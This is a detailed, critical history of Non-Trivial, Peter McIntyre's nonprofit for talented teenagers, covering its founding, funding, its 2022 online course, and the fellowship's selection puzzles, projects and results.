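# Non-Trivial: its founding by Peter McIntyre and its early history

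## Who founded Non-Trivial, and why it aimed at teenagers

Non-Trivial is a nonprofit that runs free online programmes for talented teenagers who want to work on major global problems. Peter McIntyre started it around 2022, after training in medicine and then spending nearly five years at the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It first offered career advice, then a short web course. Since December 2022 it has run a selective fellowship in which teenagers carry out their own projects. Non-Trivial (2025) reported more than 40,000 applications by the summer of 2025. Most public information about its beginnings comes from McIntyre, the organisation or its funders.

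Non-Trivial grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. Some give part of their income to charities they judge unusually cost-effective, and others choose a career for the good they expect to do in it. 80,000 Hours, which advises the second group, is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its co-founder William MacAskill dates it to October 2011. Its readers are mainly students and graduates, so most have already chosen a subject to study by the time they find it.

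### McIntyre's career before Non-Trivial

McIntyre spent seven years studying to be a doctor before he concluded that he could do more good outside clinical medicine, according to *How to (actually) change the world*, the public listing for Non-Trivial's course. While still at medical school in Australia, he co-founded Effective Altruism Australia, which raises money for charities that help the global poor. *Peter McIntyre and Biscuits*, his personal web page, puts the sum raised at more than $10 million. Another co-founder, the medical doctor Brenton Mayer, joined 80,000 Hours in 2017, according to its *Meet the team* page.

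At 80,000 Hours, McIntyre set up the one-to-one advising service, the job board and some workshops that no longer run. He also advised hundreds of graduates. According to *Peter McIntyre*, a staff profile from GovAI, the research centre he later joined, he also created programmes placing people at leading AI companies and policy organisations. He left partway through this period to help set up Alameda Research, a quantitative trading firm, and run its operations. He returned in 2018 and left for good in early 2021. During these years he also built Conceptually, a website and weekly email that explains useful concepts. He reports that it has had over half a million readers, though he acknowledges that they may be bots.

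McIntyre's background is in starting programmes, and he introduced himself that way in *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, his launch post for the fellowship. Neither his web page nor the course listing mentions any earlier job teaching school pupils.

### The argument for reaching people before university

McIntyre's case for starting with teenagers is spread over several short texts. Pieced together, the argument is that choosing a degree narrows a person's later options, that most teenagers choose without asking which of the world's problems matter most, that a short programme can get them to ask, and that what they decide at 16 or 17 still guides them years later. He states the claim about degrees outright, and the claim about programmes is the stated purpose of the ones he built. The argument also needs the claims about what most teenagers do and how long a change lasts, but those two are reconstructions.

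Non-Trivial wrote in its review of 2024 that it wants pupils to consider how they could make a difference before "option-constraining decisions, like what to study at university". *How to choose a degree for Earning to Give and Research* (2013), published by McIntyre's former employer 80,000 Hours, had called the choice of what to study one of the most important early career decisions many people face (earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate). McIntyre's own life is mixed evidence for this. He spent seven years on medicine, but he was still able to leave, and his second career went well. His case suggests that people who change field can lose time, but measuring the loss would require following similar students through different degrees, counting how many later change field, and finding out what the change takes from them. The loss probably varies a good deal, since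 a British 18-year-old who enters medical school has committed to far more than an American who can wait a year or two before declaring a major.

In its 2013 advice, 80,000 Hours suggested that anyone not set on certain professions should lean towards mathematical and technical subjects. If a rule that short captures most of the benefit, a teenager could learn it in a minute, and a longer programme would need some other justification.

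To support the claim that most teenagers choose without thinking about problems, 80,000 Hours offered only the judgement that people "probably" put too little systematic effort into the decision. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, collected better data by surveying about 200 people whom its advisers thought capable of good longtermist work (work to improve the long-term future). Most had recently made career changes that the grantmaker approved of. It reported in 2021 that respondents had first encountered effective altruism or similar ideas at an average age of 20, and that they named 16, on average, as the best age to do so. About a quarter had encountered the ideas at 18 or younger, although few projects aimed at that age group. Respondents often added that hearing of the ideas before university would have helped them plan their time there, including what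 to major in.

The grantmaker's survey was the closest thing to quantitative evidence in the early case for school outreach, but it covered only people whom advisers had picked out as promising. It was unlikely to include anyone who had heard the same ideas at 16 and not been interested, or who had taken them up and dropped them at 19. A survey asking ordinary university applicants how they chose their subjects would give much more direct evidence about the claim.

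The same survey also gives a reason to wait until university. Respondents named effective altruism groups more often than anything else when asked what had most increased their expected impact, and on one measure university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the groups' effect. A pupil who would meet the ideas at a university group anyway gains only a few years from meeting them at school, and the value of those years depends largely on which degree the pupil chooses in that time.

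It was unclear whether a short programme could change a pupil's plans, and some of the earlier history was discouraging. SHIC, an effective altruism project for schools, announced in March 2019 that it would suspend its outreach, according to the list of posts in the EA Forum's *Effective altruism outreach in schools*. Two months later Catherine Low published *High School EA Outreach*, a long review of such efforts. It reported that pupils had influenced existing school fundraisers so that around 10,000 New Zealand dollars went to charities favoured by effective altruists, a real effect, but on donations rather than careers. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some school projects had reported less success, but replied that these were less targeted and so were weak evidence about outreach to carefully chosen pupils. That is fair, but it leaves the case for targeted outreach resting on alumni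 who recommended the camps they had attended, and gifted, motivated teenagers tend to do well with or without a camp. Comparing applicants who just won a place with applicants who just missed one would separate the effect of the camp from the effect of choosing such pupils.

A commenter on Low's review doubted that the change would last, arguing that teenagers think about what they will do later but often drop those plans when they get to college. In its review of 2024, Non-Trivial acknowledged that its participants, aged 14 to 20, are typically several years away from being able to help solve pressing problems, and that two years was too short a time to assess its impact. Finding out whether the change lasts would require following participants into their first jobs, and someone who found Non-Trivial at 16 in 2022 turned 20 in 2026.

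### Camps, scholarships and an online alternative

When McIntyre began, gifted pupils were usually introduced to these ideas at in-person summer programmes. The best established was SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a two-week programme under the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Its students typically show exceptional ability in mathematics, and many rank high in national or international competitions. Open Philanthropy gave it $304,000 for 2016 and 2017, largely because it thought well of several instructors. In August 2022 it gave another $700,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality*, the grant notice from the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, attributes the grant to SPARC's teaching of quantitative reasoning and the grantmaker's belief that the programme could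 also encourage students to pursue projects related to effective altruism. ESPR was a similar camp in Europe. The Apollo Fellowship, a smaller camp for competitive debaters, taught effective altruism and received about $322,000 from Open Philanthropy in four grants.

The new Atlas Fellowship offered talented pupils from around the world an 11-day programme and a $50,000 scholarship, according to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million for the fellowship's summer programme and scholarships in March 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *Atlas Fellowship* lists a further $1.8 million that December.

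On 16 July 2021, some months after McIntyre left 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy issued a public call for proposals for programmes covering effective altruism, longtermism and related subjects for promising people aged 15 to 25. It named SPARC and ESPR as models but also wanted reach that they could not easily provide, with programmes that could engage hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year, including people who live far from any existing community. It wanted staff used to talking with young people about new ideas while respecting their intellectual autonomy, and it warned that such programmes can harm young people by putting them in environments where they have bad experiences. A year later, Open Philanthropy had received 93 applications and given out over $5 million. The grant notices for Non-Trivial do not mention the call, so it is unknown whether McIntyre applied through it,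 but his project closely matched the request for scale.

An online programme suited this aim because each extra participant costs little. A camp needs more beds, flights and instructors for every extra dozen pupils, and school pupils often can't travel easily or afford to. Web lessons avoid these limits and don't require selection, so a curious 15-year-old with no competition medals can start one. McIntyre's first fellowship was also online and offered $500 scholarships, a hundredth of what Atlas gave.

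When Non-Trivial announced its course in July 2022, it acknowledged that the lessons had no community component, and that some people report this as one of the most valuable parts of the movement's introductory discussion groups. Unlike the course, a camp also lets pupils spend days with adults who already work on the relevant problems, which the 2021 call listed among the marks of a good programme.

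### From career advice to a course

Non-Trivial began as a careers service. An early version of its wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, calls it "Non-trivial Pursuits" and describes it as an organisation that provides free career advice to talented young students. An editor later changed the description to an online platform that introduces talented teenagers to core ideas in effective altruism. The original name, a pun on the board game Trivial Pursuit, suits a careers service better than a course.

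A second trace appears in the comments under the July 2022 announcement. A reader complained of a broken feedback form, then worked out that the link came from a newsletter whose web address contained the words "fulfilling impactful careers" and "non-trivial pursuits". McIntyre replied that the form was old. So a newsletter on careers existed before the course did. Neither trace shows how many people read it or what advice they got.

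The early version was close to 80,000 Hours for a younger audience, and McIntyre had built 80,000 Hours' advising. By July, Non-Trivial was distinguishing between the two. It said that both organisations wanted more people working on the most important problems, but that 80,000 Hours helped university students and older people make career decisions, while Non-trivial (as it spelled its name that summer) would introduce ideas to teenagers. No published account explains the change. One plausible reason is that a 15-year-old has few career decisions to make.

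Non-Trivial has no single founding date, but the evidence narrows the range. McIntyre left 80,000 Hours in early 2021. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the crypto exchange FTX, opened to the public in late February 2022. Its award to Non-trivial Pursuits is dated May 2022, so the project had a name and a plan by then. In the 12 July announcement, McIntyre wrote that he had spent the past two months working on the course, so that work also began in May. The career-advice phase therefore fell between early 2021 and the spring of 2022.

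### The first grants and the collapse of FTX

Three awards belong to this period.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Peter McIntyre | £142,793 (about $165,257) | None given |
| Future Fund | Non-trivial Pursuits | $1 million | May 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | Non-trivial Pursuits | £766,380 plus $64,800 (about $1,005,000) | July 2022 |

The grant to McIntyre personally covered a retreat for people in the effective altruism movement and work on a new project to introduce high school students to the movement's ideas. Open Philanthropy does not say how much went to each. It is unclear whether this grant came before or after the general support grant of July 2022. Open Philanthropy calls the project "early-stage" in its notice, which suggests an earlier date. But the dollar figure implies an exchange rate of about $1.16 to the pound, against about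 $1.23 for the July grant, and sterling did not fall to $1.16 until around September 2022. That suggests a later date, though a funder may convert a sum long after awarding it.

The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy each awarded about $1 million, and with the personal grant the three awards total roughly $2.17 million. The EA Forum wiki article gives $1 million "from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy" as of July 2022, which appears to describe a joint sum. An earlier version credited the whole $1 million to the Future Fund, citing the fund's own list of grants. An editor then added Open Philanthropy's name without changing the figure.

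McIntyre had an old connection to the Future Fund's backers. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* names FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, as the main funder of the foundation that housed the fund, with major contributions from colleagues including Caroline Ellison, then co-chief executive of Alameda. McIntyre had left Alameda about four years earlier. It is unknown whether the connection helped him; by mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, many to effective altruism projects.

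FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the Future Fund ended with it. No public source shows whether Non-Trivial had received all of its $1 million by then, or whether it later had to return any. McIntyre thanked both funders in the July announcement, which suggests that some of the money had arrived or was on its way. Open Philanthropy later spent $753,162 on career transitions for individuals affected by the fund's end and supported some affected organisations through separate grants, but the known notices of Non-Trivial's grants do not describe the money as a replacement for Future Fund money. Non-Trivial (2023) mentioned in a hiring notice that by late 2023 its fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures, a registered charity that gave the project a legal home. If that charity had received the Future Fund's money, any demand for repayment would have gone to it first.

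Whatever became of the $1 million, Non-Trivial launched its first fellowship in December 2022, a month after the collapse. The general support that Open Philanthropy had awarded in July would be enough to explain how it did so.

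## The free online course of 2022

On 12 July 2022, five months before the fellowship, McIntyre announced "How to (actually) change the world", a free web course that he and his collaborators had built in about two months with support from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. It had seven lessons of 5 to 10 minutes each, with quizzes, footnotes, asides for curious readers and links to further reading. The course ran on a platform the team had built for it. McIntyre called it a beta and expected readers to find plenty of errors.

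Anna Thomsen did the illustration, and Christina Hanna did the logo and design. McIntyre also thanked other contributors and the dozens of people who had sent comments, and took responsibility for all errors. He acknowledged that almost none of the ideas in the course were original. *How to (actually) change the world*, the later listing for the course, names only him as its creator.

### What the lessons taught

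Two of the lessons were about how much good one person can do. The opening lesson, "You can save lives without medical training", asked readers to compare people in different jobs by the number of lives they save, and made the case for donating. The other, "How not to throw away your best shot", dealt with careers. "Most attempts to help don't work" covered the gap between good intentions and results. It probably included two of the course's quiz questions, which asked whether PlayPumps (roundabouts meant to pump water as children played on them) are effective and whether the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, is likely to be helping. Judging by their titles, "We radically improved the world, and could again" drew on past progress, and "Identifying and tackling prejudice" dealt with whose interests people overlook. The last two lessons taught methods of reasoning.

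"Making decisions under uncertainty" introduced expected value, a way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The lesson's example was a coin flip in which the player had an even chance of winning a $1 coin or nothing, so the expected value was 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0, or 50 cents.

The lesson's written definition of expected value left out the step of adding up the outcomes. John Walker pointed this out in September 2022, in a comment on EA Handbook's *Expected Value* (2022), a Forum post linking to the lesson. The omission doesn't affect the coin example, because the losing outcome is worth zero, but it can mislead when an outcome is bad. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of helping ten people and a 50% chance of hurting four to the same degree. Counting only the hoped-for outcome gives 5, while the full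 sum is 5 − 2 = 3. Walker suggested a definition that included the sum and an explanation of expected value as a long-run average. Another reader later wrote that the new wording helped a great deal. The faulty sentence is almost identical to one in Conceptually's *Expected Value*, on McIntyre's older site of explanations, so he probably reused it. The worked example on that page, a drug that succeeds 60% of the time, does add up both outcomes.

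*Non Trivial Course Notes*, a web page by someone who took the course, records an example closer to the course's purpose. A nuclear meltdown is very unlikely, but safety measures can still be worthwhile because a meltdown would be so damaging. If an accident would kill 10,000 people, a measure that lowered its chance by one in a thousand would save ten lives in expectation. The learner added that the method fails in extreme cases. If a stranger promises $100 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of telling the truth, the promise has an expected value of $10,000, but few people would pay close to that for it.

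"Real impact isn't replaceable" taught counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened anyway. The learner's notes give the example of two soup kitchens, one with plenty of volunteers and one that might close without one more. If each serves 100 meals in an evening, an extra volunteer may add no meals at the first but all 100 at the second. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* uses the same reasoning to argue that becoming a clinical doctor does less good than it first seems, partly because there are already thousands of doctors.

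The learner objected that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would become a doctor, then realized that a shortage of doctors would make medicine a high-impact career again. So the advice depends on what other people are doing. A teenager would need to know roughly how crowded a field is now and will be when they graduate before they could learn much about a career from the soup kitchen example.

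### How it differed from 80,000 Hours and the EA fellowships

The announcement compared the course with McIntyre's former employer, 80,000 Hours, which served older readers with careers to plan and had far more material. Much of that material was written for people who already understood effective altruism fairly well. McIntyre wanted lessons short enough to hold a newcomer's attention, with ways for readers to test their understanding as they went.

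In the announcement, McIntyre also presented the course as a complement to introductory EA fellowships, which are reading and discussion groups that last several weeks and are unrelated to the project fellowship that Non-Trivial later ran. He argued that some people want to know what they will be learning before they commit to a programme of that length, and that many more have never heard of effective altruism but would be glad to have learned about it.

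On 30 August 2022, an EA Forum user called PHA posted *Red teaming introductory EA courses*, a critical review that gives estimates for the alternatives.

| Introduction | Format | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial | Seven interactive lessons | 35 to 70 minutes |
| Princeton's course on Coursera | Lectures, weekly quizzes and a writing assignment | 10 to 15 hours |
| EA Handbook | Eight modules, mostly text | 12 to 16 hours |
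| Virtual Introductory EA Program | Reading and eight weekly discussions | About 24 hours |
| 80,000 Hours podcast series | Ten episodes | About 24 hours |

Between 34% and 61% of the virtual programme's participants dropped out, depending on how the rate is calculated, according to figures its organisers gave the reviewer. An hour-long preview might have kept some of them from starting a programme they would not finish. The virtual programme also needed one facilitator for every four to six participants, while Non-trivial's lessons needed none.

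PHA scored the courses on 21 features that research links to better learning, and found that they generally lacked feedback, multimedia and practice at recalling material. PHA also scored Non-trivial, but left it out of the detailed critique because time was short and courses with higher enrolment took priority. The closest thing to an outside assessment of the course therefore contains little about its content.

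On 23 July, eleven days after the launch, the EA Handbook, the movement's standard set of introductory readings, linked to the lesson on uncertainty. The virtual programme used the Handbook for its preparatory reading, so the lesson, written for teenagers, also became part of the material for adults.

### Reception on the EA Forum

The announcement scored 184 points in the EA Forum's voting and received 48 comments. In *Effective altruism education*, the Forum's list of posts about teaching the movement's ideas, only a post about Khan Academy has a higher score. Most of the comments were friendly, and one reader reported that a friend was hooked within five minutes. But the audience already liked effective altruism, and the course's critics were mostly adults recalling themselves as teenagers. Their comments don't show how teenagers used the course, and no published figures show how many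 started or finished it.

The longest discussion was about tone. One commenter thought the bright, cute design would suit 13- and 14-year-olds, but would have been put off by it themselves after about 15, when they wanted to read whatever adults were reading. They also found the first quiz question, a simple arithmetic problem, condescending. A second commenter said that by that age they too would have avoided anything openly aimed at adolescents. McIntyre agreed that some talented teenagers feel this way. He replied that he tried to keep the word "teenager" off the site and wrote as if for himself at his current age but without the knowledge he had gained, though he was not at all sure he had got the tone right. The team also conceded that the first question might be too easy, but said that easy questions build confidence while hard ones spark curiosity.

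Other readers did not find the design childish, and compared it to the style of technology start-ups or of Coursera and Khan Academy. Another critic, who went through the opening lessons almost line by line, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the footnotes and "TL;DR" summaries suited aspiring PhD students and that the woman in one illustration looked like a caring mother rather than someone a teenager would want to become.

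A high-school student who commented found the course far more accessible than the introductory and in-depth EA fellowships, where the unfamiliar information and big words had been overwhelming. This is more useful than another adult's guess, since the student was the right age and had tried the alternatives. But the student had already completed two EA programmes, and the later course listing recommends the lessons to people who have not yet completed an introduction to effective altruism. The comment is not evidence of how those people would have reacted.

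One reader also found it condescending to make the quizzes compulsory, and would have preferred optional puzzles. McIntyre answered that the quizzes were by far the most popular feature among the users he was interviewing, and that anyone who wanted to skip one could quickly enter a dummy answer. The reader accepted that skipping was easy but worried that a compulsory quiz implies that the site's makers know better and the visitor is there to be judged. McIntyre's interviews are the only evidence from users in the exchange. He did not say how many users he interviewed or how he chose them, and people who agree to be interviewed about a course have usually not left at the first quiz. McIntyre was more concerned about difficulty, since the early questions might be too easy and the later lessons did not build enough on one another.

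The line-by-line critic had a related objection to a quiz question about which of two people saves more lives. The critic chose the answer marked "not quite" right, and protested that the question had no correct answer. A nutritionist who donates nothing might help whole communities avoid malnutrition, while an engineer might pay for vitamin A supplements, and a short quiz can't supply enough facts to decide between them. This objection seems stronger than the one about tone. Marking an answer wrong is reasonable in arithmetic, but on a disputed question it can teach pupils which conclusion their teachers prefer. Non-Trivial reported in its 2024 review that it had since checked whether participants in its programmes were forming their own views.

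Several readers disliked having to sign in before they could see a lesson, and one gave up on the course because of it. McIntyre said that accounts let users track their progress, which was one of their favourite features, and that learning about effective altruism could otherwise mean facing an overwhelming number of links. He had listed opening the lessons to everyone as a possible change but had not got to it before the launch. When a reader asked whether he had compared versions with and without the sign-in, he said the site did not yet have enough traffic for such tests. PHA listed compulsory registration as a drawback of Princeton's course too, because it could be a barrier to entry. In May 2025 a reader who followed the Handbook's link still met a sign-up page, and read an article by 80,000 Hours instead.

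The same line-by-line critic thought the course leaned too heavily on earning to give. The opening lesson told readers that they could probably do "a heroic amount of good" this way in any job, and the critic thought teenagers might prefer more direct ways to help. McIntyre did not answer this in the thread. The critic appears to have tested only the first two lessons, and the announcement promised more on careers, so the criticism may not apply to the whole course. Still, a reader who stopped after ten minutes would have learned little beyond the argument for donating. PHA criticised Princeton's course for the same emphasis, arguing that earning to give is demanding and can put newcomers off.

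The remaining objection was to a suggested change. To explain why some problems are neglected, Non-trivial had contrasted cancer research, which already occupies many able people, with preventing engineered pandemics and governing advanced AI. A commenter proposed asking readers to imagine being among the first people to discover that cancer was a problem. McIntyre liked the idea and promised to change the text to something similar. Another commenter then warned that the new version could sound "epistemically fishy", because cults and scammers also tell recruits that they are learning something rare and important. This commenter believed that effective altruists had good grounds for their claims, and recommended explaining those grounds straight after the pitch. McIntyre did not reply. The advice was sound, particularly for readers of 14 or 15, who may have had little practice in checking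 such claims.

### The end of the course

Some time after the launch, a commenter returned to the announcement to ask why the website no longer featured the short course and was now all about the fellowship. Nobody replied. By late 2023, *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, the organisation's hiring notice, described its work in terms of the fellowship. In its review of 2024, Non-Trivial dated its "first program" to two years earlier, which fits the fellowship but not the course. The EA Forum's *Non-Trivial*, which McIntyre last edited in July 2025, does not mention the course either.

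The lessons stayed available after they left the main site, so Non-Trivial seems to have stopped promoting the course well before it stopped offering it. The learner's notes link to a lesson at a separate address reserved for the course. Handbook readers were still being asked to sign up in May 2025, and the course listing gives dates running to the end of that year, though the course is now marked as closed.

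Neither the hiring notice nor the 2024 review gives a reason for the shift from the course to the fellowship, so we can only infer one. The most likely reason is weak demand. McIntyre had written at the launch that he would decide whether to keep developing the platform mostly on whether enough people wanted to use it, and his remark about traffic suggests that few had come by then. The fellowship drew more than 25,000 applications in its first year. That contrast would have given a small team good reason to move its effort, although the fellowship also offered money, which makes applications a poor measure of interest in the ideas. The fellowship could also let teenagers meet each other, which the course had not done from the start. But it was less accessible, because it had room for only a small share of its applicants, while anyone willing to sign in could take the course.

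## The fellowship: format, selection and results

Non-Trivial dates the launch of its fellowship to December 2022, and McIntyre announced it on the EA Forum on 10 January 2023. It was an eight-week online programme for people aged 14 to 20 who had not yet started university. Each fellow would get a $500 scholarship and start a project in research, policy or entrepreneurship. Prizes totalling up to $30,000 would go to the projects with the most progress, the most promise and the best presentations. Applicants needed no background in effective altruism. McIntyre cared more about whether they could become interested in such a project than about how much they had already learned.

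The post is unclear about who could apply, first offering the fellowship to students all over the world, then describing a cohort of teenagers "in the EU/UK". One commenter took it to be for Europeans and questioned the timing, because the programme ran during the school year and universities there often demand very high grades. Nobody replied. One cohort still ran in term time, from 30 October to 22 December 2023, according to TeenLife's *$500 scholarship to start solving the world's most pressing problems* (2023), but the 2024 fellowship ran from 8 July to 30 August, and later ones have also been in the summer.

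### The puzzle test

Applicants also had to take a puzzle quiz. The same commenter called it essentially an IQ test that leaned heavily on English vocabulary and probability. The synonym questions, and to a lesser extent the analogies, were much easier for native English speakers. The quiz also showed applicants their results, which the commenter thought would encourage them to practise for the test and guess at the cutoff, and might leave some feeling inadequate. None of the four comments on McIntyre's post answered these objections.

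The language objection was serious for a programme that hoped to find talent anywhere. Fellows need enough English to take part, but a synonym question can depend on a word they would never need during the eight weeks. Showing the scores seems less harmful, since applicants who thought practice would help would have practised anyway.

The application later put more weight on reasoning. By spring 2024 it had sections on probability, brainteasers and game theory, according to Non-Trivial's *Summer program for high schoolers* (2024). *Non-Trivial Questions* (2025), a rejected applicant's write-up, describes three brainteasers from the 2025 application. One asked for a text of up to 140 characters that a human reviewer would recognise as human but an AI reviewer would classify as AI-generated. Another was set in 2045, when scientists could copy a human brain into a computer. A runaway trolley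 was heading for a human worker, and applicants had to give the smallest number of emulated brains, if any, for which they would sacrifice the worker.

The remaining question was a game for five applicants. Each submits a number, and the organisers subtract the sum of all five from 50. Each player's score is the result multiplied by that player's own number. If everyone picks 5, each scores 5 × (50 − 25) = 125, the best result they can get by all choosing the same number. But a player who expects the others to pick 5 does better with 15, scoring 15 × 15 = 225 while the others get 75 each. If all five reason selfishly, they end up at about 8.3, where nobody can gain by changing their number alone, and each scores about 69.

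The applicant first chose 5 to show altruism, then switched to 25, believing that deriving it showed more mathematical ability. Twenty-five is the best choice if the other four numbers add up to zero, but if all five players had chosen it, each would have scored −1,875. Non-Trivial has not made public how it marks such answers, so it is hard to know whether it rewards cooperation, calculation or a good explanation of either.

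These questions need less vocabulary than a list of synonyms, though applicants still have to read some dense English. Applicants can also get outside help with them. For the 140-character question, the applicant had an AI system write a short poem whose initial letters spelled "HUMAN" in Morse code, which was arguably a clever answer to that question but would be cheating on most others. In 2026 the organisers excluded applications with verified dishonesty for the first time, according to an update from Non-Trivial and Leaf, a similar programme whose charity now houses Non-Trivial. Some applicants in earlier years may therefore not have earned their scores. In November 2026 Scholarships360, a scholarship directory, still listed a 20-minute puzzle quiz among the requirements for the next intake.

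### New programmes before and after the fellowship

In 2024 Non-Trivial added the Finalist Program, a shorter programme for a larger group, and 420 people completed it that year. Non-Trivial then renamed it the Research Foundations Program. It lasts four weeks, according to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, a directory listing. Participants learn the basics of research, examine their values, compare global problems and plan a career, using weekly worksheets and discussions on Discord. Those who finish get a certificate and a book.

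Non-Trivial now chooses its fellows from the participants in this programme, so it can see four weeks of someone's work before offering them a place, whereas the initial application takes about 45 minutes. The fellowship still lasts eight weeks. According to Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*, fellows work alone or in a team, with individual mentoring from a facilitator. They find a project, study the problem in depth, refine their idea and build a proof of concept. After several rounds of improvement, they present the result at a Demo Day.

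For 2025 Non-Trivial also planned a third programme, for 6 to 12 Research Scholars. According to Borderless' *Research Scholars Program*, they would do original research with a leading researcher for at least 10 hours a week over 12 weeks, from 16 August to 1 November. Selected applicants had an extra stage in which they discussed their desire to make a difference and answered critical-thinking questions, but they did not need a research idea. The 2026 update from Non-Trivial and Leaf gives results for the other two programmes but does not mention the Scholars, so it is unclear whether the third programme continued.

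The basic scholarship had risen from $500 to $2,000 by July 2025, according to the EA Forum wiki. The maximum award fell from $15,000 in 2023 and 2024 to $10,000 in late 2025. *Online incubator with mentorship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, gives the $10,000 figure. A larger basic scholarship helps teenagers who would otherwise need a summer job most, since they cannot count on winning a prize.

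The range of projects narrowed more gradually. In March 2024 Non-Trivial invited applicants to start a "research or policy project", leaving out entrepreneurship, though a hiring notice two months later still listed research, policy and entrepreneurship. By July 2025 the wiki entry, which McIntyre had just edited, mentioned only "impactful research". A teenager is more likely to finish a small piece of research in eight weeks than to start a company, and judges can compare two papers more easily than a paper and a business. Policy remained part of the fellowship, however. Non-Trivial's *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* lists the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy among the sponsors of topic awards in 2026.

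### What the fellows worked on

A team of three won $17,000 in 2023 for a proposal on security at AI companies, taking first place in both the main competition and a separate one on AI governance. Their write-up, *Winning Non-Trivial Project*, starts with the risk that someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief could then cheaply remove the model's safety restraints by training it further. The team argued that companies would underinvest in security because it is expensive and a company that neglects it can move faster than its rivals.

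Their answer was to borrow practices from industries that already guard against determined attackers, such as the rule in nuclear security that two people must control a sensitive operation together. The plan had four stages:

- a survey and report on security at AI companies by 2025
- voluntary adoption of advanced practices by three companies by 2026
- an industry-wide commitment by 2027
- government enforcement by 2030

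The fellows preferred an externally enforced standard from the start, but thought setting up a regulator would take too long. They acknowledged that companies policing themselves would probably adopt some practices only partly. By January 2024 they had put the opening survey aside for lack of free time, and did not plan to return to it within a year. This is a common problem with student projects, because prizes are awarded for plans that take years to carry out, while the students still have exams.

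The project may still have changed what its authors did next. In a comment under *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, a first-prize winner wrote that the fellowship had given them confidence and moved their career plans from cybersecurity and finance to AI safety. McIntyre wanted this kind of change, but this is one account, from someone who was encouraging people to apply for jobs at the organisation.

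Another fellow tried to measure "scout mindset", the writer Julia Galef's term for wanting to find out what is true even when it contradicts one's beliefs. *Developing a Psychological Scale to Measure Scout Mindset* describes two tests. In one, people rated how far they agreed with statements about themselves, such as whether they stick to their personal identity no matter what. The other looked like a logic test but had two defensible answers that rested on different assumptions, so a person's choice might reveal their biases. The fellow gave both tests to parents recruited on Facebook and to Cambridge undergraduates, expecting the students to score higher.

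The Cambridge students did score higher, by about 6 points out of 100 on the questionnaire and 16 on the reasoning test. The fellow concluded that the tests might be valid, but admitted that 102 responses across both tests were far too few and that at least 400 participants would have been better. The main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that Cambridge students would also do better on a reading comprehension test, so their higher scores are weak evidence that either test measures scout mindset. The fellow also found that the two tests agreed, but only by comparing group averages. Showing that they measure the same trait would require checking that individuals who score high on one also score high on the other. Even so, designing two tests, piloting them and recruiting strangers to take them is a lot for a school pupil to do in eight weeks.

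Other projects have included forecasting dengue, detecting plant diseases and choosing sites for refuges after a nuclear war. Non-Trivial's *$500 Scholarship Opportunity* (2024) also mentions a classifier that detects AI-generated artwork. In 2024, only 18% of projects scored above 8 out of 10 at Demo Day, and Non-Trivial aimed to raise that to 30% the following year.

### Plans to expand

In October 2023 Non-Trivial had a team of two and a fellowship budget of about $1 million a year. It planned to increase its capacity 3.5-fold, to 700 fellows a year, by the end of 2024, and advertised for a head of fellowship and a program associate to help.

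Stefan Torges, a former co-lead of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused on preventing large-scale suffering, became head of fellowship and ran both selection and the programme. By May 2024, the team had grown to three and Non-Trivial (2024) was seeking a head of outreach and communications to help it support more than 1,000 teenagers. Mary Renaud got the job, which involved building partnerships with elite competitions, as the organisation had already begun to do by sponsoring the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

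The fellowship grew much more slowly than planned. The target for 2024 was 350 fellows, half the capacity announced the previous autumn, but 132 graduated. This was mainly because Non-Trivial cancelled two of its three planned cohorts to make more progress on hiring. It still missed its hiring targets, which it blamed on overestimating its own capacity. The remaining cohort was also smaller than advertised, with about 150 fellows selected for 200 places.

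Cancelling cohorts may have been the right decision for such a small team. Mentoring is harder to scale than a web course because someone has to read each fellow's work. The fellows who did take part rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.0 out of 10 on average, up from 8.5 in 2023. They rated the worksheets 7.8, up from 6.8, after the team rewrote three of them. The highest-rated parts were the Discord community and question sessions with speakers including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Peter Singer.

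### Selectivity and university places

By the end of 2024, Non-Trivial had received more than 35,000 applications and about 300 fellows had graduated, or roughly 0.9%. Non-Trivial later claimed an acceptance rate of 0.75% on its fundraising page, but the figures beside it, 450 fellows from more than 40,000 applicants, give about 1.1%. These rates are very low partly because a free application that takes under an hour and offers a scholarship will attract many people with little chance of getting in, so they are weak evidence of how good the successful applicants are.

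Test scores and university places give a better idea of that. The 2024 review reported both, along with the number of people each figure was based on. "Top universities" means the Ivy League and the top ten in the *Times Higher Education* ranking, and the share was calculated only from people who already had a university place.

| Group | Average SAT score | Share at top universities |
|---|---|---|
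| 2023 fellows | 1564 (37 people) | 67% (48 people) |
| 2024 fellows | 1558 (61 people) | 43% (37 people) |
| 2024 finalists | 1533 (35 people) | 20% (20 people) |

Non-Trivial summarised the last column by saying that about 57% of its fellows end up at such universities. That figure pools the two years of fellows, 67% of 48 (32 people) and 43% of 37 (16 people), to give 48 out of 85. It rests on fewer than a third of the fellows who had graduated and doesn't show the large drop between the two years.

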